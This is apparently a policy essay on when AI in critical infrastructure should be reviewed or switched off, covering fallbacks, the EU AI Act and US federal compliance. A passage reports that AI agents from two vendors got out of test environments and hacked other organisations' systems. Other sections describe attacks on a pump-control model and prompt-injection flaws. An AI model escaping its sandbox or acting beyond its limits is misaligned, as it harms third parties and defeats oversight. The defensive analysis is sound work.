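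Vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices, so the agencies want contracts to specify when AI features can be turned on or off, and to give the operator control over this. Vendors should also explain what AI their products contain and where it runs, and tell customers if they find signs that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator should still test the off switch, because a feature could disappear from the screen but keep running in the background.

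The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds at which operators should return to non-AI systems. The figures in their generator-maintenance example mostly measure whether the purchase was worthwhile. A single number for every industry would make little sense, because an error that hardly matters in a reservoir could kill a patient on a ventilator. But this leaves each operator to do most of the work of setting its own thresholds.

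### What a threshold has to specify

Suppose an invented water company uses a model to control the pumps that fill a reservoir. The reservoir holds 10,000 cubic metres, and the model tries to keep it full enough while buying electricity when it is cheap. To write a usable rule for returning to the old controls, the company has to decide:

- what to measure, such as the gap between the water level the model predicted an hour ago and the actual level, using a sensor the model does not rely on
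- how large the gap may be, say 5 percentage points
- how long it must last, say three checks in a row at 15-minute intervals
- who acts, such as software that switches over automatically and alerts the staff
- what takes over, such as an older controller that starts the pumps when the reservoir is 50% full and stops them at 85%
- when the model may return, say after a week of making predictions without control and staying within 3 points

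The stricter limit for returning prevents the company from switching back and forth between the two systems.

Requiring three checks in a row reduces false alarms. If 2% of checks exceed the limit by chance, a rule based on single checks would trigger about twice a day. A rule requiring three in a row would trigger about once every three and a half years if the checks were independent. But one hot afternoon can make several predictions wrong, so the company should test how often the rule would have triggered on past data.

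The waiting period also makes the rule too slow for some attacks. Suppose the reservoir is 90% full and the model has predicted a steady level. An attacker then makes the model run the pumps at full speed, which adds 1,000 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. The gap reaches 5 points after 30 minutes, but the third check beyond the limit comes 60 to 75 minutes after the attack began, when the reservoir is already overflowing.

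The company therefore needs another safeguard that acts immediately, such as a simple float switch that cuts the pumps at 95%. The switch would stop this attack after half an hour, whatever the model did. The slower rule is still useful for detecting a model that is gradually getting worse.

Neither safeguard would catch an attacker who keeps the error at 4 points, perhaps to waste electricity for months. Neither would respond when somebody publishes a new attack that nobody has yet used on this company. A complete set of rules would include a security trigger, such as a failed attack test.

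### Removing the AI step by step

How quickly the fallback must take over depends on the process. If the reservoir is 60% full, must not fall below 20%, and supplies 500 cubic metres an hour, the time available with the pumps off is:

(6,000 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 8 hours

That leaves enough time for someone to drive to the pumping station and start the pumps by hand. An electricity grid stores very little energy, so supply and demand have to match from second to second. Grid controls need an automatic fallback because a person could not get there in time.

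With enough time to plan, the water company could remove its model in this order:

1. List the AI and everything that relies on it. The pumps are obvious, but the team that buys electricity may also use the model's forecasts.
2. Confirm that the fallback works. The old controller may have lost its connection or have settings from before the town grew. The company should also check the controller's security. After attacks on hundreds of US water systems, Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should not have been connected to the internet. A fallback in that condition could be easier to attack than the AI.
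3. Rehearse manual operation on a quiet day, with a full reservoir and the AI ready to return. Staff should time the exercise and repeat it on the night shift. If it takes five hours, it is safe to start with the reservoir 60% full but not at 35%, when only three hours are available.
4. Cut the AI's write access, which is its ability to send commands. The company should block the commands at the controller or in the network, because an attacker who controls the AI may be able to undo a setting inside it. The controller must hold a safe setting until the fallback takes over.
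5. Switch to the fallback, one pumping station at a time if possible.
6. Watch the water level, pressure and alarms more closely than usual. If it is safe to leave the model connected as a reader, staff can also compare its recommendations with what the fallback does.
7. Install the patch in a maintenance window, a period when the company can afford to have the equipment out of service. It should first try the patch on test equipment, then on real controllers that are not in service.
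8. Run the usual tests after an update, and trigger the fallback on purpose to check that the patch has not broken it.
9. Restore write access last, after the model has given only recommendations for a while.

If an attacker already controls the model, the company should go straight to the fourth step, provided the controller can hold a safe setting. The company will then be relying on a fallback it has not just rehearsed, so it should do the first three steps routinely instead of waiting for an emergency.

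The design of the network can make the fourth step easier. In July 2026 CISA and allied agencies advised operators to build dedicated isolation points into their operational technology, so that they can contain an attack while still providing essential services (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). With an isolation point between the AI and the controllers, staff could cut off the AI without finding every account and connection it uses.

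### Lost manual skills

A fallback that depends on people can stop working without anybody noticing if staff lose their skills. The December 2025 guidance warns about this but gives no figures on how quickly it happens. The review of 74 studies that ARI cites covers a related problem, automation bias, and found that people supervise less well once an automated system has given them an answer. That is a reason to worry about how well staff check an AI system, but it doesn't show whether they could still run the plant without one.

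Manual operation can restore service when attackers compromise remote controls. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The attack did not involve AI, but the recovery depended on equipment that people could operate by hand and crews who knew how to do it.

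A reviewer should check each shift separately. If the procedure needs two trained people and the night shift has one, the company has no manual fallback at night. The agencies point out that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained. The water company could have staff run the pumps without the model one day a month. It would use less cheap electricity on those days, but it would also find out whether the old controller still works.

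### Equipment that cannot stop

Many industrial systems run continuously and can install updates only during planned maintenance, which may be months away. *AI Attacks on OT*, a December 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that operators who cannot patch control systems within three days should concentrate on reducing their exposure to the internet, which they can do on their own schedule. Ampyx Cyber advises such operators and so has an interest in the subject, but the argument seems right.

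For an AI system, reducing exposure also means limiting who can influence its data. The water company might keep its pumps running but stop the model from using readings that arrive over a public mobile network. If the company has two controllers, it can update one while the other runs the pumps. A second controller is expensive, but it would also help when the first one breaks down.

### Safety certification

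CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment, and that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office systems. Even if an operator gets approval for equipment that includes a model, retraining the model could mean repeating some of the assessment. The operator may hesitate to fix a known weakness because doing so would put the certificate in doubt.

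One solution is to keep the AI out of the functions that need certification. The water company's float switch can stop the pumps whatever the model outputs, so engineers don't have to reassess the switch when they retrain the model. This works only if the switch is independent of the model. If both use the same sensor, an attacker who falsifies that sensor's readings could defeat both.

Removing the AI can raise the same problem. If the operator has changed its equipment since installing the model, nobody may have assessed the old controls with the new equipment. The operator should have both the AI and the old controls assessed with the equipment at the start, when the engineers are already there.

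### Features that need the vendor's cloud

Some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work. An operator that disconnects such a device to stop an attack may unexpectedly lose ordinary functions that depend on the vendor's servers. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on the operator's premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. Operators would be wise to test the answer by disconnecting the product from the internet for a day during planned maintenance.

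Cloud services can also fail when the operator most needs them. According to ARI, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so a utility that uses a hosted model to plan repairs after a blackout could lose the model in the same blackout. Data centres are also military targets, and in March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Any utility that depends on a hosted model should plan for it to become unavailable without warning, and it could use the same plan if the model were deliberately suspended.

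### When many operators depend on one model

A few companies build the models behind most AI tools and train them on overlapping data. ARI quotes NIST's term for this, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model or algorithm and so tend to fail together.

A single compromised software update can spread to many systems. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant whose affected extension had 964,000 installations. ARI reports that the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

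When several operators depend on the same AI model, a suspension can affect all of them at once, just as an attack can. If somebody finds a serious weakness in a model that ten water companies use to run their pumps, all ten may have to switch it off in the same week. A company's fallback plan, even if otherwise good, may then fail if it assumes the others are working normally.

Suppose ten companies each need 12 outside engineers for three days to return to their old controls, and all ten have a contract with the same firm, which has 30 engineers. The firm can help two companies at a time, so the last two will wait 12 days. A review of any one company would have found its plan sound. The same could happen with spare parts, or with staff whom neighbouring companies have promised to lend each other.

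The companies could avoid this by using different models, but each product might then receive less scrutiny, whereas ten small utilities that share a product can also share the expense of testing it. Different products may also be less diverse than they look if their vendors use the same underlying model. It may be more practical for the companies to share a model but keep different fallbacks, and to agree in advance who switches over first. A company with a nearly full reservoir and a tested compensating control can wait longer than one with neither.

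### Comiter's shared vulnerability maps

In a 2019 Belfer Center report, Comiter recommends that policymakers require operators to find such dependencies by mapping how the compromise of one dataset, model or system would affect all their others. Comiter calls this "rapid shared vulnerability mapping". Operators do the analysis beforehand so that they can look up the affected systems as soon as they discover a compromise. The maps should also form part of their plans for responding to attacks.

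A simple map for the water company might look like this:

| Shared asset | Pump control | Leak detection | Work-order agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical sensor records | Trained on them | Trained on them | Not used |
| Vendor's cloud | Not used | Runs there | Runs there |
| Hosted language model | Not used | Not used | Depends on it |

If the company discovers that somebody has tampered with its sensor records, it knows at once that pump control and leak detection are both suspect. Without knowing this, staff might use the leak detector to check whether the pumps are behaving normally. The map should also include fallbacks, since a backup model trained on the same records may have the same weakness.

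Comiter's maps each cover the systems of a single organisation, so they would not show that ten companies use the same model. Somebody would have to combine the maps, and New York's inventories could be a starting point. But knowing whether a model is generative does little to identify shared dependence. A useful inventory would also name the model and its version, the vendor, the main datasets, where the model runs, and the fallback. Operators may not know all of this about a product they bought, which is another reason to make the vendor provide it under the contract.

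A combined map would be valuable to an attacker, because it would show which model to attack to disrupt the most utilities. The regulator would have to protect it, perhaps by telling each operator only about its own dependencies. Keeping the map up to date would also take work, since one revised twice a year could be wrong for nearly six months after a vendor changes its model.

### Should an essential system stay on while it is vulnerable?

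One view is that operators should keep essential systems running while they repair them. A town that loses its water suffers immediately, even if no attack would ever have come. A shutdown may also achieve the attacker's aim, if that aim was to disrupt the service.

The argument that switching off is dangerous is strong when it refers to the service, though people often apply it to the AI. The town needs water, but it doesn't need a model to choose the pump speeds. If the old controller can keep the reservoir full at a somewhat higher electricity cost, the company can suspend the model without interrupting the supply. The argument supports keeping the AI in control only if the fallback would be more dangerous than the vulnerable system.

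The opposing view is that a system nobody can safely switch off should never have had control. As a precedent for this caution, Comiter mentions that in 2019 part of the US nuclear control system still used 1970s technology, because the vulnerabilities of newer computers were too great a risk there.

The best reason for this view is that the AI will sometimes stop working even if nobody decides to suspend it. The vendor may withdraw the model, a cable may break, or an update may go wrong. Suppose a working fallback costs the water company 1m a year, and a failure of the AI without one would cost 60m. If the company counts only the 1% yearly chance of having to switch off the AI because of an attack, the expected loss is 0.6m a year and the fallback seems too expensive. If the chance of losing the AI for any reason is 5%, the expected loss is 3m a year and the fallback is worth buying. A security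 review that counts only attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that the company doesn't need a fallback.

However, the principle goes too far if it requires that people can always take over by hand. Some fighter jets are too unstable for a pilot to fly without computers, so their designers rely on several computers instead of a manual mode. An electricity grid with millions of small power sources may also become too complex for people to balance manually. The guidance allows for this by accepting traditional automation as a fallback. The fallback needs to be able to take over in time and not share the AI's weaknesses.

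The principle is also more useful before installation than afterwards, because it does not help a company decide what to do immediately if switching the model off could leave a town without water. The company may have to keep the model on within tighter limits while it restores the fallback. But it should not extend the model to a second reservoir until it has shown that it can run the first reservoir without the model.

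## Authority: who can order a review or a shutdown, and what happened when agencies had to comply

The water company can decide for itself to review its pump model, repair it or switch it off. If it chooses not to, someone else needs legal authority to make it act. That authority can be the power to require a review, require a repair or stop the system's use. One body may hold only some of these powers. New York's utility regulators have ordered companies to list their AI systems, but listing a system doesn't repair it or take it out of use. A regulator that can stop a system but can't require a review will probably learn of a weakness only after an accident.

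As of late 2026, who can order a review or a shutdown depends on the country and the sector, and in the European Union also on when the system first went on sale.

### What the EU's AI Act covers so far

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from biometric data or keeping critical infrastructure safe. Others are part of products covered by Annex I that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".

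The EU's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Even then, it may be unclear whether a particular system is high-risk. In a water supply, the category covers "safety components". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The water company's model exists to save electricity, and under the amendment's preamble, systems meant only to optimise performance do not meet the purpose test. But the model could still qualify if its failure might leave a town without water. A company with a float switch and a working fallback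 could argue that no such danger exists. This seems reasonable, since the fallback does make a failure less dangerous.

### Systems already on the market

The amendment also rewrote Article 111's rule on older high-risk systems. The table combines the new rule with the article's provisions on other older systems.

| Already on the market or in service | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Any system that does something the Act prohibits | No exemption |
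| High-risk system for private operators | Only after a significant change in its design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's own large IT systems, such as its border databases, from before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model from before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |

The exemption for private operators covers systems already running when the rules begin to apply. According to the amendment's preamble, it also covers units sold later, provided the first unit of the same type and model went on sale before that date. A vendor that lawfully sells one pump controller in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption has no end date unless the vendor intends the product for public authorities.

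The delay for general-purpose models is shorter, but it covers some that are easy to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the March 2026 competition. Google released it for general use in June 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

### The case for exempting older systems

The best argument for the exemption is that people relied on the earlier law. A hospital may have bought a system that met every rule at the time, trained its staff on it and signed a ten-year contract. A new rule could force the hospital to replace a working system. Compliance can also cost more for an old system than a new one, because the vendor may have kept poor records of the training data or gone out of business. Vendors also need to know which rules apply to a product before deciding whether to sell it.

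The European Union gives some of these reasons in its preamble. It wants to give vendors enough time and clear rules, and it expects higher costs because technical standards and national authorities are not ready. But late standards are a reason to postpone a requirement, not to keep a private operator's system exempt long after the standards arrive.

The exemption also makes the doubtful assumption that a system's security risk stays the same as long as its design does. This is roughly true of a lift, but an AI system's approval can go out of date even if its design doesn't change. The exemption covers the oldest unchanged systems, which are the ones Comiter most wanted operators to review.

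The exemption could also discourage repairs. If a vendor learns that attackers can manipulate its exempt model, it can keep the exemption by leaving the model alone. Retraining the model might lead a regulator to find a significant change in design, and the vendor would then have to meet every requirement for a new high-risk system. A small software patch probably wouldn't count as significant, but the vendor may not want to take the risk. The EU could reduce this problem by stating that changes made only to remove a security weakness don't end the exemption.

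As a compromise, lawmakers could exempt older systems from most of the new requirements but still require a security review. Reliance and cost are good reasons not to make every old system meet every new rule, but much weaker reasons not to spend a few weeks testing a copy of the system by attacking it. The 2030 deadline for public authorities shows that lawmakers can protect reliance by giving several years' notice, and a fixed date provides as much legal certainty as a permanent exemption.

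### The operator's duty to suspend

Article 26 requires the operator of a high-risk system to suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities if the operator has reason to think that the system presents a risk. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists this duty alongside duties to monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The duty to suspend use starts on the same postponed dates, so no operator has it in December 2026.

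The duty applies only to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that attackers could trick into paying false invoices might not trigger it, even if the losses ruined its operator.

The duty to suspend a system also depends on what the operator knows. If an operator's test attack on its own system succeeds, the operator has a reason to suspend it. An operator that never runs such a test can more easily say it had no reason to worry, so a duty to suspend is much stronger if the operator also has a duty to test.

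Article 26 has no exception for essential services, so a water company without a working fallback would have to choose between breaking the law and endangering the town. With a fallback, it could comply without interrupting the supply, which is another reason to build one before the duty starts.

### What national authorities can do

National authorities have powers under *Article 79*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The procedure works like this:

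1. An authority with enough reason to think that an AI system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act. The companies involved must cooperate.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority requires them to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't be longer than 15 working days.
3. If they don't take adequate action in time, the authority itself restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system in its country.
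4. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For prohibited practices, the period is 30 days.

The Act defines "withdrawal" as stopping a product on its way to customers, and "recall" as a measure that can disable systems customers already use. The power to recall therefore matters most for a vulnerable system in operation.

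Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority would struggle to use it against a system that is merely easy to attack. The authority has to find a breach of the Act, and the cybersecurity requirement will not apply for at least another year. Until then the power is mainly useful against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

An older system may stay beyond regulators' reach even after December 2027, because the amended Article 111 exempts the companies responsible for it from the whole Act except the prohibitions. Regulators might get around this with the power described in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, which lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This power would suit AI security well, since a system can meet every formal requirement and remain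 open to prompt injection. But a vendor could reply that the Act does not apply to its older product, and the wording of Article 111 seems to support that reading. Regulators can still use other product-safety laws, which the Act leaves in force.

The 15-day limit may also be too long in an emergency. If somebody publishes a working attack and the weekly risk rises to 5%, as in the distributor's example, the chance of a successful attack over three weeks is about 14%, not counting the risk while the authority evaluates the system. An authority in that situation should set a deadline of a few days.

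### What the European Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms, such as Meta's content filter on Facebook. National authorities still supervise safety components of critical infrastructure and most companies that only use somebody else's AI.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and appoint outside experts. It can then order corrective measures and, as a last resort, withdraw or recall the system. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. However, if a national authority asks the AI Office to act, it can take up to four months to say whether it will.

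The Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, it may request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious Union-wide risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

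Recalling a hosted model would work quickly, but every customer would lose it at the same time. A recall would be much less effective for a downloadable model, because people would keep the copies they already have.

### The investigations reported in December 2026

An early test of these powers may involve Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

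The companies may have a defence in the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

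One possible reply is that the exemption does not protect tests of a model that is already on sale. Another is that it excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world. The companies could answer that they meant to run a simulation and that the exclusion covers only deliberate real-world trials. It is hard to predict which reading would win.

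The dispute is about vendors' tests, but it also matters to operators. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on sale to act on dangerous behaviour that the vendor saw months earlier.

### Private operators in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so authority over a private operator depends mostly on the operator's sector. For road vehicles, the safety regulator, NHTSA, has strong powers. It can investigate a suspected defect, demand information from the manufacturer and order a recall.

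In December 2023, after a two-year NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update sent over the internet, and the cars stayed on the road. This kind of recall is a required repair, unlike an EU recall that takes a system out of service. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash.

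In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked down, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software. Neither Cruise's case nor Tesla's involved an attacker, but the same powers could apply if an attack exposed a safety defect.

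Outside such sectors, no federal agency appears to have a general power to make a private company review its AI system or switch it off because it is easy to attack. This would leave a retailer's purchasing agent or a law firm's document assistant uncovered. CISA's orders to disconnect products bind only federal civilian agencies. The FTC, which protects consumers, can take a company to court or agree a settlement. In December 2023 it obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance. But the FTC had to build a case about unfair treatment of customers, and Rite Aid had already used the technology for years. Building such a case is a slow way to deal with a weakness that an attacker could exploit within days.

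### The order to federal agencies

The US government has more authority over its own AI, and it has used that authority on systems already in service. On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025). The memo covers "new and existing AI", so a system's age doesn't exempt it, but it excludes national security systems.

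The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, or critical infrastructure and other important assets. This holds even if a person makes the final decision, which is sensible because people often follow a system's advice. The memo also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, and the safety functions of critical infrastructure.

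Agencies had a year to put seven minimum practices in place for each high-impact use:

- testing before deployment, with a plan for reducing the risks
- a written impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- continued monitoring of performance and security
- training for the people who use the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
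- a way for affected people to appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

If a use did not comply by 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI functionality, but it could keep the rest of the computer system running. The memo also requires agencies to have a plan to stop using AI that performs poorly until they have corrected the problem. If an agency can't reduce the risk properly, it must stop using the AI permanently.

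OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already introduced similar practices under the previous administration. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply but could ask for an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. They therefore had two years to prepare before April 2026.

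### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* (FedScoop).

| Agency | What it reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented the practices for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Why the four left service |
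| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short; listed one high-impact use | How many uses it stopped, and which |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; kept one high-impact use | Monitoring plans unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | No appeal process listed for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Why it changed its mind |
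| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system | One deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Had ended nothing | Its inventory does not show risk levels |

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had published no update and did not answer. Some of the most sensitive government uses of AI are in these departments. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* had earlier reported that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had nine high-impact uses, such as facial recognition, and had not finished the required assessments.

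The Department of Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that a deadline can work. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 systems, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. About one in 24 of its deployed high-impact systems left service. Because the department reported on its own systems, the form can't show whether that share was low because most of them were sound or because the department judged them leniently.

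On a strict reading of the memo, NASA and the EPA should each have stopped their remaining high-impact use on 3 April unless they had a waiver, because some required practices were incomplete. Neither seems to have done so. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed two gaps.

### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, published an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version.

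The department had generally filled in the missing safeguards, but the rules no longer covered several systems. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity-checking app for travellers as not high-impact, without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier descriptions of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress".

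In contrast, the department reclassified an airport-screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. It also corrected the entry for an ICE translation tool, which had been in use for a year while the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

The department retired four uses altogether. One was a score that ICE had used since 2019 to predict whether people would abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The department did not explain why it retired the score, so the review may not have been the reason. An outside expert guessed that the score hadn't been useful.

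Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened to these systems between April and July. If the safeguards were missing on 3 April, the department should have stopped using the systems until it added them, but the inventory does not show whether it did.

### Ways out of the duty to stop

An agency had three main ways to avoid stopping a non-compliant system: reclassify it, call it a pilot, or grant a waiver.

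| Way out | What the memo requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | For the presumed categories, a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer and a public summary | Energy's two Copilot tools |
| Pilot | Limited scale and duration, the chief AI officer's certification, and the minimum practices where practicable | ICE's licence-plate reader |
| Waiver | A written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a new certification every year | A document-search tool at Los Alamos |

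Very few waivers were in use, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant one without OMB's approval. The officer has to find that following a practice would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The Los Alamos waiver covered only the independent review of a tool that the Energy Department did not consider high-impact anyway.

One likely reason is that reclassification is easier. A waiver exempts a system from one or more named practices and has to be renewed every year, while a decision that the system isn't high-impact exempts it from all seven with no yearly renewal. Operators will tend to reclassify systems when rules make formal exceptions demanding but leave the definition flexible.

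The Energy Department may have been right to reclassify its two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office tools, and a tool that drafts emails and summarises meetings is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights or safety. But when an agency reclassifies a use around the deadline without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

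The Copilot example also shows a weakness in using the definition for security. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An assistant like this may decide nothing important but still read a great deal of confidential material, so a definition based on decisions will overlook it. A definition that also considered privileges and exposure to outsiders would include it.

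### What the federal review shows about security

The seven practices cover much more than security, and they require surprisingly little of it. Agencies must monitor security, and the memo names deliberate manipulation as the last of seven factors that can contribute to AI risk. But none of the practices expressly requires anybody to attack the system. All 90 uses at Veterans Affairs could comply without a single attack test. The results therefore give no estimate of how many federal AI systems are too easy to attack. (Agencies have separate rules for authorising computer systems, but these are also not specific to AI.)

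These cases are better evidence of how organisations behave when told to fix their AI or stop using it. Many agencies produced records they probably would not have published otherwise, and some retired systems. Others missed the deadline, kept incomplete systems running or changed the labels. A security review with the same structure would probably meet the same responses, and perhaps more reluctance, because it is more embarrassing to publish a finding that outsiders can control a system than to disclose an unfinished training plan.

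The rules could be written to prevent some of this. They could require agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade and keep the earlier safeguards visible in the inventory. They could also bar a system that has been fully operational from returning to pilot status unless the agency actually reduces the number of people the system affects.

### Self-review and outside review

Federal agencies were judging themselves, since even the "independent" reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency and may depend on the same managers for promotion.

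Self-review still has advantages. The operator knows how staff use the system, has access to its data and logs, and can start immediately. No outside body could quickly examine every high-impact system in the government. An operator that tests its own system can also keep the details of a successful attack from potential attackers.

Its weakness is that the people who decide whether a system passes often have reasons to want it to pass. The relabelled systems at Homeland Security are what one would expect from reviewers with that interest, though they don't prove bad faith.

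Outside reviewers find things that agencies leave out. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and check their data. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, by the privacy group EPIC, reviewed 31 agencies' plans and found them mostly vague and detached from real uses. At Homeland Security, journalists spotted the deleted safeguards by comparing two public versions of a list.

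But these reviewers worked mainly from documents, which reveal little about whether an attack would succeed. Some documents are also out of reach, such as the Labor Department's impact assessment forms, which FedScoop reports are kept in what the department calls a "secure repository". GAO published two more reports on federal AI in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) on purchasing and another on its privacy concerns, but neither audited compliance with the April deadline. So no outside body appears to have checked the agencies' answers systematically. GAO can make recommendations but can't order an agency to stop using anything.

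Outside reviewers can be wrong too. They may misunderstand how staff use a system, or look for a dramatic finding that justifies their fee. If the operator chooses and pays them, they may be as lenient as its own employees.

Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. Operators could test all their systems, while an outside auditor with access to copies of them repeated the tests on a random sample. Suppose nine of the 90 systems at Veterans Affairs had passed when they should have failed. An auditor who retested 10 at random would have about a 67% chance of choosing at least one of the nine, and one who retested 20 would have about a 91% chance. The operator wouldn't know which systems the auditor would choose, so it would have a reason to test them all properly. The auditor should also sample pilots and recently reclassified systems, since a sample from only the high-impact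 list would miss them.

The auditor must also be able to trust the information it receives. Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the accident in San Francisco. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An auditor that runs its own tests and reads the original logs is harder to mislead than one that relies on the operator's account.

Comiter's clause leaves open who decides what happens if the auditor finds a system too vulnerable and the operator disagrees. Article 79 offers a reasonable model because it lets a national authority restrict a system first and deal with other countries' objections afterwards. Suspending the system first makes sense when there is a working fallback. If there isn't one, the regulator should hear from the people who run the service before it orders a shutdown.
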